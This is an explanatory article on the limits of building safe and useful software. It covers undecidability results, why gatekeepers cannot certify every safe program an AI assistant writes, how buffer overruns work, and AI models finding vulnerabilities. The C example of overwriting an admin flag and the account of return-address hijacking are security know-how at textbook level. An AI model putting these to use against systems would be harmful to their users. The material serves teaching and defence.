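# Can absolutely safe and useful computer systems be built?

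## What would an absolutely safe and useful computer system be?

An absolutely safe computer system would never cause harm, on any input or in any circumstance. A useful one does work that people want done. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A computer in a locked crate harms nobody, and an ordinary laptop is useful even though its programs misbehave fairly often. Whether one system can have both properties matters more than it used to, because software now controls aircraft, medical devices and chemical plants, whereas until about 1980 engineers seldom let it control dangerous machinery directly.

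Most of the difficulty comes from general-purpose computers, whose owners can give them new tasks by loading new programs. Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing* that people set up the earliest large electronic machines, such as the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), for each new job by re-routing cables and setting switches by hand. A modern computer only has to open another program from its memory. This is very convenient, but it makes safety hard to guarantee, because the computer's maker cannot inspect programs that nobody has written yet.

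Usefulness comes in degrees. A pocket calculator accepts varied inputs but runs one fixed program, while a laptop runs whatever its owner installs. The controller of a water pump may never change its program, but it acts on the physical world through a motor. The more inputs a system accepts, programs it runs, and physical effects it has, the more a safety guarantee has to cover.

### Correct and still dangerous

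A specification states exactly what a program must and must not do, so that someone can check the program against it. A program is correct if it behaves as its specification requires. Correctness is therefore a relation between the program and its specification. People write both, and may make mistakes in either.

Suppose a specification requires a routine to return the square root of any number from zero upwards, and 0 for any negative number. A programmer writes a routine that does exactly this, and an engineer uses it in a pump controller. The controller measures the pressure drop across a narrow stretch of pipe, and the flow of water is proportional to the square root of that drop. If the flow is below target, the controller's specification requires it to speed up the pump.

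Now suppose a technician fits the sensor backwards. A real drop of 4 units reaches the routine as −4, and the routine returns 0 when the useful answer is 2. The controller registers no flow and speeds up the pump. The real drop rises to 9, the reading becomes −9, and the routine still returns 0. Both programs are correct throughout, but the controller keeps speeding up the pump until the pipe bursts.

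Changing the specification so that a negative reading stops the pump would have saved this pipe. But if the pump cools a reactor or drains a mine, stopping it may be the worst response. So no response to −4 is safe in every setting, and nobody can tell from the routine alone which one is safe here.

*Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who treated the specification as a logical "firewall" between two concerns. The "correctness problem" is how to design an engine that meets the specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether an engine that meets it is the one we would like to have. In the pump house, somebody had solved the correctness problem but not the pleasantness problem.

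The field's standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have either property without the other. The pump controller could meet its specification for ten years, which would make it reliable in the narrow sense, and still burst a pipe whenever someone reversed a sensor. A controller that crashed every afternoon into a harmless state would be unreliable but, for some pumps, safe. However, the paper counts a service as failed either when it does not comply with the specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. By that definition the burst pipe is a failure, even though both programs were correct in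 the sense used here.

In the same taxonomy, security combines confidentiality (no unauthorized disclosure of information), integrity (no unauthorized alteration) and availability for authorized users. In practice, security differs from other properties because it involves an opponent. A buffer overrun, which is a read or write beyond the block of memory set aside for some data, may sit in a program for years without doing anything, but an attacker who finds it can choose an input that triggers it and causes harm.

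### What the standards bodies mean by "safe"

Outside computing, the people who write safety standards long ago stopped using "safe" in its absolute sense. ISO and IEC, the two international federations of standards bodies, publish a guide for them. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A safe product can therefore hurt someone, provided it does so rarely or mildly enough for society to accept. The guide treats the everyday reading of "safe", protected from all hazards, as a misunderstanding, and advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

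The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), stated more bluntly, "There can be no absolute safety." It described safety as a balance between freedom from risk and other demands on a product, including utility.

This is sensible policy for helmets and chain saws, but it is a convention rather than a proven result. The 2014 edition justifies it on the grounds that all products and systems include hazards. That is hard to dispute for physical products but less obvious for programs, which have no physical parts to slip or wear out, and which can sometimes be proved to have a property for every possible input. Whether such proofs make software an exception is in dispute, so "absolutely safe" must keep its strict meaning here of zero residual risk for the harms in question.

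### Summerfield's article

*Are “Safe” Computer Systems Possible?* (Summerfield, 1994), an article in the C++ programmers' magazine *Overload*, informally defines a safe system as one that produces correct output for every possible input, as long as nobody has physically damaged it. If the input is invalid, the correct output is a signal that it is invalid. In this definition, output is correct if it meets the specification. But a specification may itself require dangerous behaviour, and mathematics cannot find that kind of mistake. The article therefore focuses mostly on correctness, where mathematics offers some hope.

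Testing a system on every possible input is rarely practical, because the number of input combinations usually grows at least exponentially and the time needed soon exceeds a human life. For example, a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, and adding a third 32-bit number would multiply that time by about four billion. A proof doesn't have this limit, because it can establish a statement for every natural number at once.

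A proof needs something exact to prove, though, and Summerfield shows how far ordinary language falls short with a one-line specification: the system will output the square root of the input. It leaves open which kinds of number the system accepts, what it should do with −4, and what it should do with an input that is not a number at all. Careful drafting closes some of these gaps, but in Summerfield's view English will always leave others, so specifications need a mathematical language with a formal semantics, meaning fixed rules that give each statement exactly one meaning. (Summerfield also cites Gödel for the claim that nobody can prove a specification complete. That is a loose use of Gödel, whose theorems concern what formal systems can prove. The plainer reason is that no full list of what people want exists to compare the specification with.)

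According to the article, ordinary programming languages are unsuitable for this purpose because the meaning of a piece of code can depend on the compiler, the program that translates it for the machine. Its example is a line of C in which a slash is followed by an asterisk, which some compilers treat as division and others as the start of a comment. The example is weak, because the 1989 C standard had already settled that case in favour of the comment. But the standard left the effect of many other constructions undefined, which gives the article's general complaint better support.

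The remedy is a language restricted enough for a machine to check proofs in it. Summerfield proposes one built on primitive recursive functions, which are roughly programs in which every loop has a maximum number of repetitions, set before the loop starts. Every such program finishes, and one can calculate in advance how much memory it will need. The programmer gives up unbounded loops, which repeat until something happens, however long that takes, and with them some computations that a less restricted language can express. Not every C program can be translated into the restricted language.

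Summerfield thinks this loss is smaller than it looks. A loop that reads numbers until a certain value arrives can be rewritten to also stop after some very large number of readings. If that limit is the largest 32-bit number and one reading arrives each second, the two loops behave differently only after 136 years. Hardware is finite anyway, and a counter that reaches 65,535 may return to 0.

In 1994 hardly anyone used formal methods. Summerfield blames a lack of tools and a specification language so low-level that using it was like programming in binary. There was also little proof that the effort was worthwhile. Most projects that used the methods reported considerably fewer errors, but they also spent more time and work, and the extra care alone might explain the improvement.

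The argument in the article that has aged best is that, even with the language and the tools, a correct program does not make a correct system. Somebody would also have to verify the processor and its support chips, the operating system, the compiler and the proof checker, and show that the compiled program is equivalent to its specification. Everything that a guarantee takes for granted in this way is now called the trusted computing base. Summerfield expected broad success on all of it, and thought correct systems might arrive in "the next millennium", then six years off. But truly safe systems were, in the article's words, "as desirable and as remote as the end of the rainbow". Vendors might well sell correct systems as safe, but they would be safe only by remote chance, because nobody could guarantee that the specification never required something dangerous.

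### The argument in steps

The following argument combines Summerfield's reasoning with a theorem about what programs can determine about other programs and a worry about powerful machines.

1. No checker handles every program. No single algorithm can take any program whatever and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether it will do a given kind of harm.
2. Tests sample. Outside very small systems, testers try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and circumstances.
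3. Proofs hold relative to assumptions. A proof shows that a program meets its specification if the trusted computing base works and the surroundings are as the specification's writers supposed.
4. Restrictions cost function. Designers can make a system easier to guarantee by limiting what it computes, accepts or touches, and it then does less.
5. So any useful system keeps some residual risk.
6. The cost of that risk grows with capability, because a system that can do more can also do more damage when it goes wrong.

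The first four steps are meant to rule out four ways of getting a guarantee: an automatic judge, experience, proof, and simplicity. Step 5 follows only if there is no other way and if engineers cannot combine these four so that each covers the others' gaps. For instance, an engineer might restrict a program until it is easy to prove correct, then test the assumptions behind the proof.

Step 5 is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the risk is never exactly zero, which would be true even if the chance of harm were one in a million billion, a risk few people would worry about. If it means that the risk is always large enough to matter, it needs numbers, and there are none in steps 1 to 4. Step 6 is meant to make the weaker reading worrying, because even a very small chance of harm might be too much if the possible harm is big enough.

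### Three claims that people run together

Arguments on this subject often slide between "no method certifies every program", "no program can be certified" and "a certified program cannot do harm".

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Most other questions about what programs do are also undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers them correctly in finite time for every case.

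The halting problem doesn't rule out proving software correct, though people regularly think it does. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalls hearing several times that it "proves that you can't prove software is correct". Turing's theorem means that every method fails on some program, but for each program that anyone cares about, some method could still work.

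Turing's own work contains a counterexample. According to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, he proved a particular program correct in "Checking a large routine", a paper he gave in Cambridge on 24 June 1949. The program computes the factorial of *n* (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*) using only addition, with one loop inside another. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* repeats the exercise with Why3, a modern verification tool. For the outer loop, the proof uses a statement that stays true on every pass (the running total equals the factorial of the counter *r*) and a quantity that shrinks on every pass but cannot fall below zero (*n* − *r*), which shows that the loop must end.

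Filliâtre's version uses "while" loops, which Summerfield wanted to give up. So the restricted language is sufficient for this sort of proof but not necessary. It guarantees that every program written in it will finish. Without it, somebody has to find a quantity for each loop that shrinks on every pass, and may not succeed.

Tools can do much of that searching. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination* (2011), change the task slightly by letting a tool answer "unknown" as long as it never gives a wrong answer. A tool that always answered "unknown" would qualify, so a useful one must give that answer rarely. They report success on moderately sized industrial programs such as Windows device drivers. They never promised an answer for every program, so the stock reaction, "Surely they got it wrong!", is mistaken. It appears in *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), a column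 on their article.

The second claim can also be argued without relying on Turing. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle because a program sits in the memory of a physical machine, and no mathematical proof can settle how a physical thing will behave. Paulson (2025) replies from a practitioner's perspective in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. People who verify a security design typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. Each such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily another proof. If "certified" means that someone has proved that the program text meets its specification, Fetzer's argument does not rule out certification, but it weakens the third claim, that a certified program cannot do harm.

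In 1960 an American missile-warning system raised a false alarm because its radars had picked up echoes from the moon (*There will always be another moonrise*). In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. If the people who wrote the specification had not thought of the moon, a program proved correct against that specification would have raised the same alarm.

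The engineer Nancy Leveson has studied hundreds of accidents involving software over some forty years. She reports in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (2020) that virtually all of them stemmed from unsafe requirements, and that none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is strong evidence about aircraft, chemical plants and similar machinery, where developers usually check the code thoroughly before anyone relies on it. It probably does not apply to security, where the code itself is often at fault and an attacker needs only one buffer overrun that the programmers missed.

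## Can one program decide whether any other program is safe?

No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is safe, even if "safe" means only that the program never writes past the end of an array. The proof starts from Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops.

### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another program's text as input, or even its own. Suppose somebody had written a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, and that correctly outputs "yes" if program *p* stops on input *x* and "no" if it runs forever. Then anybody could write this:

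```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

`contrary` can be run on its own text. If `halts` outputs "yes" for this case, `contrary` loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If `halts` outputs "no", `contrary` stops, so "no" was wrong. Either way `halts` makes a mistake, so no program can do what `halts` was supposed to do. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so faster hardware or cleverer programming won't make such a program possible.

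If a program stops, running it and waiting will eventually confirm that it does. No procedure can eventually confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one existed, running it alongside the program would eventually show whether any given program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable.

### From halting to buffer overruns

Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and build this program from them:

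```
make an array a with ten cells, a[0] to a[9]
simulate M on w
a[10] = 0
```

The last line writes to the eleventh cell of a ten-cell array. The simulation itself cannot overrun anything, because an interpreter runs it and checks every memory access *M* attempts. So the program overruns its array if *M* stops on *w*, and is safe if *M* runs forever.

A checker that correctly decided, for every program, whether that program could ever overrun an array would therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether *M* stops on *w*, one could mechanically build the three-line program and give it to the checker. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, no such checker exists. The same argument applies to any other harmful act that a programmer could put in the last line, such as deleting a file or opening a valve.

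A human reviewer would reject the three-line program at once, because its last line is obviously a mistake. This policy is sensible, but it raises a false alarm when *M* runs forever, because the bad line never executes. The proof rules out only a checker that always answers, never accepts an unsafe program, and never rejects a safe one.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice generalized the halting result to almost everything about a program's outputs. Each program computes a partial function, which has no output for inputs on which the program runs forever. Let *C* be any set of functions that programs can compute. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program's function belongs to *C*, unless *C* is empty or contains all such functions, in which case the answer is the same for every program.

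The proof uses the same construction. Assume that *C* does not contain the function with no outputs (if it does, swap *C* for everything outside it), and pick a program *q* whose function is in *C*. Now build a program that first simulates *M* on *w* and then runs *q* on its own input. If *M* stops, the new program computes the same function as *q*, which is in *C*. If *M* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so its function is not in *C*. An algorithm that could decide whether a program's function is in *C* would therefore solve the halting problem.

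So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes square roots or whether it returns 0 when given 7. Rice's theorem does not cover buffer overruns, because whether a program overruns depends on how it computes its function. For example, two square-root programs can have identical outputs even though one of them also writes a stray byte past the end of an array, into memory that nothing else uses. Both compute the same function, so no choice of *C* separates them. The three-line program is therefore needed for buffer overruns.

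### Access rights and viruses

Undecidability also turns up in systems that look too simple to compute anything. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled the part of an operating system that controls who may use what. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks certain cells for certain rights and, if they are there, carries out a short list of operations. These operations can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A typical command lets a file's owner give another subject the right to read it.

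A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not contain it before. An owner who is about to share a file would like to know whether the recipient could pass the access on to strangers. (The owner can always grant access, so the test makes sense only after removing the owner, and anyone else the owner trusts, from the table.)

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and starting table, whether a right can leak, even though the commands have no loops and the model includes no general-purpose computing. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell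 being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights, and when the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

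Designers can sometimes make the problem decidable by restricting a system's commands. If every command performs only one operation, the problem is decidable because any possible leak needs only a limited number of commands, and a program can try all sequences up to that length. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is. The one-operation limit forbids even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Forbidding creation altogether also makes the problem decidable. Forbidding deletion instead leaves it undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational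 Results* of a computer-security textbook.

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) used Turing's argument to show that no virus scanner can always correctly tell from a program's text whether it is a virus. He counted a program as a virus if it infects other programs. If a procedure *D* could correctly identify every virus, an attacker could write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* reports that it is not a virus. *D* would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

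The two possible mistakes are not equally bad, though. If *D* reports a virus, the report is a false alarm, because it causes the program to do no harm. Blocking that program loses little. Caution does more harm in other cases, because Cohen's definition also covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, and programmers need such compilers. Cohen doubted that anyone could prevent infection where people share programs widely, and he suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many. He also pointed out that a simple scanner can detect any particular virus, for instance by a characteristic first line, but that the virus's author can evade the scanner by changing that line.

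### What a gatekeeper can confirm

A less ambitious checker might keep searching for evidence and give a verdict only when it finds some. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out the limits of this approach. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to judge from the code which may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules and has unlimited time, but must back each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation could be the number of steps it takes to reach that operation, which a machine can check by running the program for that many steps.

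Call a category of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in it and never confirms one outside it. Pérez-Acle proves the following for three rules:

| Rule | Can a gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
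| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

The result in the safety row follows from the construction used above for overruns. Pérez-Acle takes that construction from a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing superintelligent AI. Watching a program long enough will reveal any violation, but a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may misbehave at the next one.

Confidentiality is harder because even some leaks are impossible to confirm. Suppose the program publishes a 0 when the secret has one value, and has so far published nothing when it has the other. If it never publishes anything in the second case, it reveals the secret, but it may just be slower. Under the response rule, a request that has waited a year may still be answered tomorrow, and no number of answered requests shows that the next one will be answered.

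A second theorem explains the pattern. For rules about visible behaviour, a category is confirmable exactly when a machine can generate a list of finite records such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. "Performs the forbidden operation at some point" fits this description, but "never performs it" does not. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program meets such a rule, but the rule protects less, because the program can publish the statement and then do the damage.

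Adding more rules to the gatekeeper's list still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any certification procedure that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the procedure certified this program, the program would find the certificate and misbehave, so the procedure would have certified an unsafe program. The procedure therefore never certifies it, the search never ends, and the program is safe. Anyone who trusts the procedure can follow this reasoning and add the program to the approved list as a special case, but the extended procedure will fail to certify another safe program for the same reason. The uncertified program is also not much longer than the procedure itself.

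### Deadlines and finite machines

Real systems usually limit how long a program may run. This makes all three rules decidable, though the response rule also requires a limit on the number of requests. One can find out whether a program does something forbidden within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps.

No checker can always be right about whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within a time limit and also be much faster than running the program for that long. Given any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker approved the program and stops without performing it if the checker refused. If the checker answers well before the deadline, the program has time to do this, so the answer is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps.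 The checker that simulated the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that simulated for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every limit. So a pre-check that is always quicker than running the program in a sandbox, where the system can block the forbidden operation as it happens, must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

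Programs written to defeat the checker are a special case, and Pérez-Acle also measured how well a simple test works on random programs. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden had happened by then. The sample had 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe. With 8 steps, the test caught all the unsafe programs of 4 instructions but approved 30.2% of the unsafe ones of 24 instructions. With 32 steps, it approved only 0.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and with 128 steps it caught every unsafe program in the sample.

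These results suggest that programs which defeat a test of reasonable length are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. But people don't write software by picking instructions at random, and even code written without malice can change its behavior very late, like Summerfield's loop limit, which takes effect only after 136 years. Longer tests also didn't reduce one kind of error. At every test length from 64 steps up, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program size. These programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so whenever the test stops, one output is longer than the other.

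Turing's argument needs unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, which makes the overrun question decidable for any real machine. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states. If a program running on it takes no further input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. So if it has not overrun after 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, it never will. But 300 bits, which is less than 38 bytes, allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

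A clever checker could skip most of those states for many programs, but Pérez-Acle's theorem limits any single checker meant to work for every program. A checker that is always right about a deadline of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps needs roughly 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some fairly short program. However, that program has to run a copy of the checker, which may take far more than *m* bits of memory. For checkers that judge only programs confined to *m* bits, the theorem shows only that the checker itself needs at least roughly *m* bits. A computer therefore cannot reliably check every program that would fit on it, but a bigger computer might, and the theorem doesn't settle how long that would take.

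Harrison and colleagues' model has the same gap. Without commands that create things, their leak question is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (it is complete for polynomial space). Researchers generally expect problems this hard to have no fast general solution, but no one has proved this.

Conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. The hypothesis states that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. Many verification tools translate questions about programs into formulas like these, so the hypothesis was a natural reason to think that checking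 finite programs must sometimes take impossibly long. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof.

The refutation removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't supply a practical method. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis don't become false just because the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm beats exhaustive search only on enormous formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still amounts to exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes every formula that any computer could store. Pérez-Acle's bounds don't depend on the hypothesis, because they come from the same kind of self-contradiction as Turing's proof.

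### What remains possible

Undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many programs. A single program is either safe or unsafe, so the question about it is answered correctly by either a trivial program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe", though the hard part is knowing which.

Deciding whether a program is safe is sometimes as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program will pass any test of practical length, but nobody can yet certify that it is safe.

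A similar program is now known to be safe. It opens the safe only if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (Primes qualify, and so does 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2.) A 2024 proof ruled out such exceptions only among sufficiently large even numbers, and it assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced a machine-checked proof that no exceptions exist, without that assumption, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026).

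Most programs that people want to verify don't contain a hidden problem in number theory, and programmers can write them with a proof in mind. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but a language designer can write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. They wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who would just have to consider restricted or individual cases.

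A gatekeeper that receives programs from strangers is in a worse position, because it doesn't choose what they send. But it rarely has to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle's last main theorem, on admission, distinguishes the programs that the gatekeeper must admit from those that it merely may admit. The gatekeeper can meet all its obligations and always reach a verdict exactly when there is a decidable set that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. If it may leave some programs without a verdict, the set need only be confirmable. For instance, if the only programs a gatekeeper must admit are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them from their text.

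Working systems already do something similar. The Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, has a verifier that admits small extension programs (eBPF) only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the sender must supply a proof of safety with each program. Finding that proof may be very difficult, but the receiving system only has to check it.

Some safe programs are rejected as a result, and a crude rule rejects many of them. Pérez-Acle counted this exactly for machines with only a few states. A rule that admits a machine only if it doesn't contain the forbidden operation admitted no unsafe ones. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the equivalent confidentiality rule, which forbids publishing anything, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact check is possible for machines this small, so these losses come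 from the crudeness of the rules. On all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, more careful methods certified 98.2% for safety without a mistake.

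## Why do buffer overruns persist, and can they be ruled out?

Buffer overruns persist mainly because most of today's operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which let a program write to memory without checking where an array ends. Other languages have checked array accesses since the 1960s. A program written entirely in one of them cannot overrun an array, as long as its compiler and runtime work properly. New software can avoid the error this way, but the world still depends on an enormous amount of older C and C++ code.

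### Eleven bytes in an eight-byte array

In this piece of C, an account record has eight bytes for a name, followed by a number that is 1 for administrators and 0 for everyone else:

```
struct account {
    char name[8];
    int  is_admin;
};

void set_name(struct account *a, const char *input) {
    strcpy(a->name, input);
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters up to and including the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. "Wilhelm" takes up eight bytes with its zero and fits exactly. "Wilhelmina" takes up eleven, and the copy doesn't stop at the end of `name`. If `is_admin` was 0 before, the record on an ordinary PC now looks like this:

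```
byte       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7 |  8  9 10 11
content    W  i  l  h  e  l  m  i |  n  a  0  0
           name                   |  is_admin
```

The last four bytes now represent the number 24,942. C treats every number except 0 as true, so a program that tests `is_admin` will treat Wilhelmina as an administrator. "Florence" also overruns the array, but only by one zero byte, which overwrites a byte that was already zero. This has no visible effect, so such an error can survive years of ordinary use.

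`strcpy` cannot check the array's size because it receives only a pointer, the address where `name` starts. C doesn't store an array's length with its address, so the programmer has to keep track of the length and compare it with the input every time.

An overrun can also give an attacker control of the program. When one function calls another, the machine usually stores the address where it should continue afterwards, called the return address, on the stack. This area of memory also holds the functions' local arrays. On most processors, a copy that runs past the end of a local array moves towards the return address. If accidental bytes overwrite that address, the program jumps to a meaningless place and usually crashes. An attacker who chooses the bytes can make the program jump to code of their choice.

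### From the Morris worm to the present

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that reached roughly a tenth of the computers on the internet. It spread partly by overrunning a buffer in a service that reported who was logged in to a machine. The service read each request into a 512-byte array using `gets`, a C function that cannot check the array's size. The C standard dropped `gets` in 2011.

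Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, was an overrun in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It read memory instead of writing to it. To check that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message and ask for it back. The request stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into its reply without checking the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys.

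MITRE, an American non-profit, ranks types of software error by how often they appear in public vulnerability records and how severe they are. In its newest ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds writes came fifth and out-of-bounds reads eighth. Three narrower kinds of overrun came 11th, 14th and 16th. Out-of-bounds writes had ranked second a year earlier, but they didn't necessarily become rarer. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the new ranking stopped counting narrow categories as part of broad ones. That is why the three narrower kinds are new to the list, and it may also be why out-of-bounds writes fell.

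The best-known statistic in this field, that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, is out of date. Memory errors include overruns and other mistakes, such as using memory that a program has already given back. Microsoft reported the 70% figure for the vulnerabilities it fixed up to 2018, and Google reported it for serious ones in the Chrome browser in 2020. In Android, memory errors fell from more than 70% of vulnerabilities of all severities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). A share can fall simply because other errors become more common, but the number of memory errors in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 by Google's earlier count.

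### AI and the backlog of old errors

In 2026, AI models began finding old errors much faster than people had. The AI company Anthropic said in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities while looking for memory corruption in open-source software (SC Media, *Anthropic*, 2026). The same model found 22 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's developers rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities fixed in 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). The developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the news site CyberScoop.

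Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629. Its models had produced almost 38,000 candidates, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94%. The main vulnerability catalogue has 95 public entries for the findings, including 45 for out-of-bounds writes. That share partly reflects where the researchers looked. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool can confirm them automatically.

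One of the errors they describe had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. A video frame in the common H.264 format consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and initially fills it with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535, so FFmpeg treats empty positions outside the picture as part of that slice and writes past the end of its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became dangerous when programmers reorganized the code in 2010. Other people had since tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated videos, but a random video is very unlikely to contain a frame with that many slices. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working attack on the error.

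A more serious overrun was in EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build the firmware that starts a computer. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces it to a wrong length calculation from April 2008. While a machine is loading its operating system over a network, an attacker on that network can send it oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size array. At minimum, the machine fails to start. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to load an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent that, was on.

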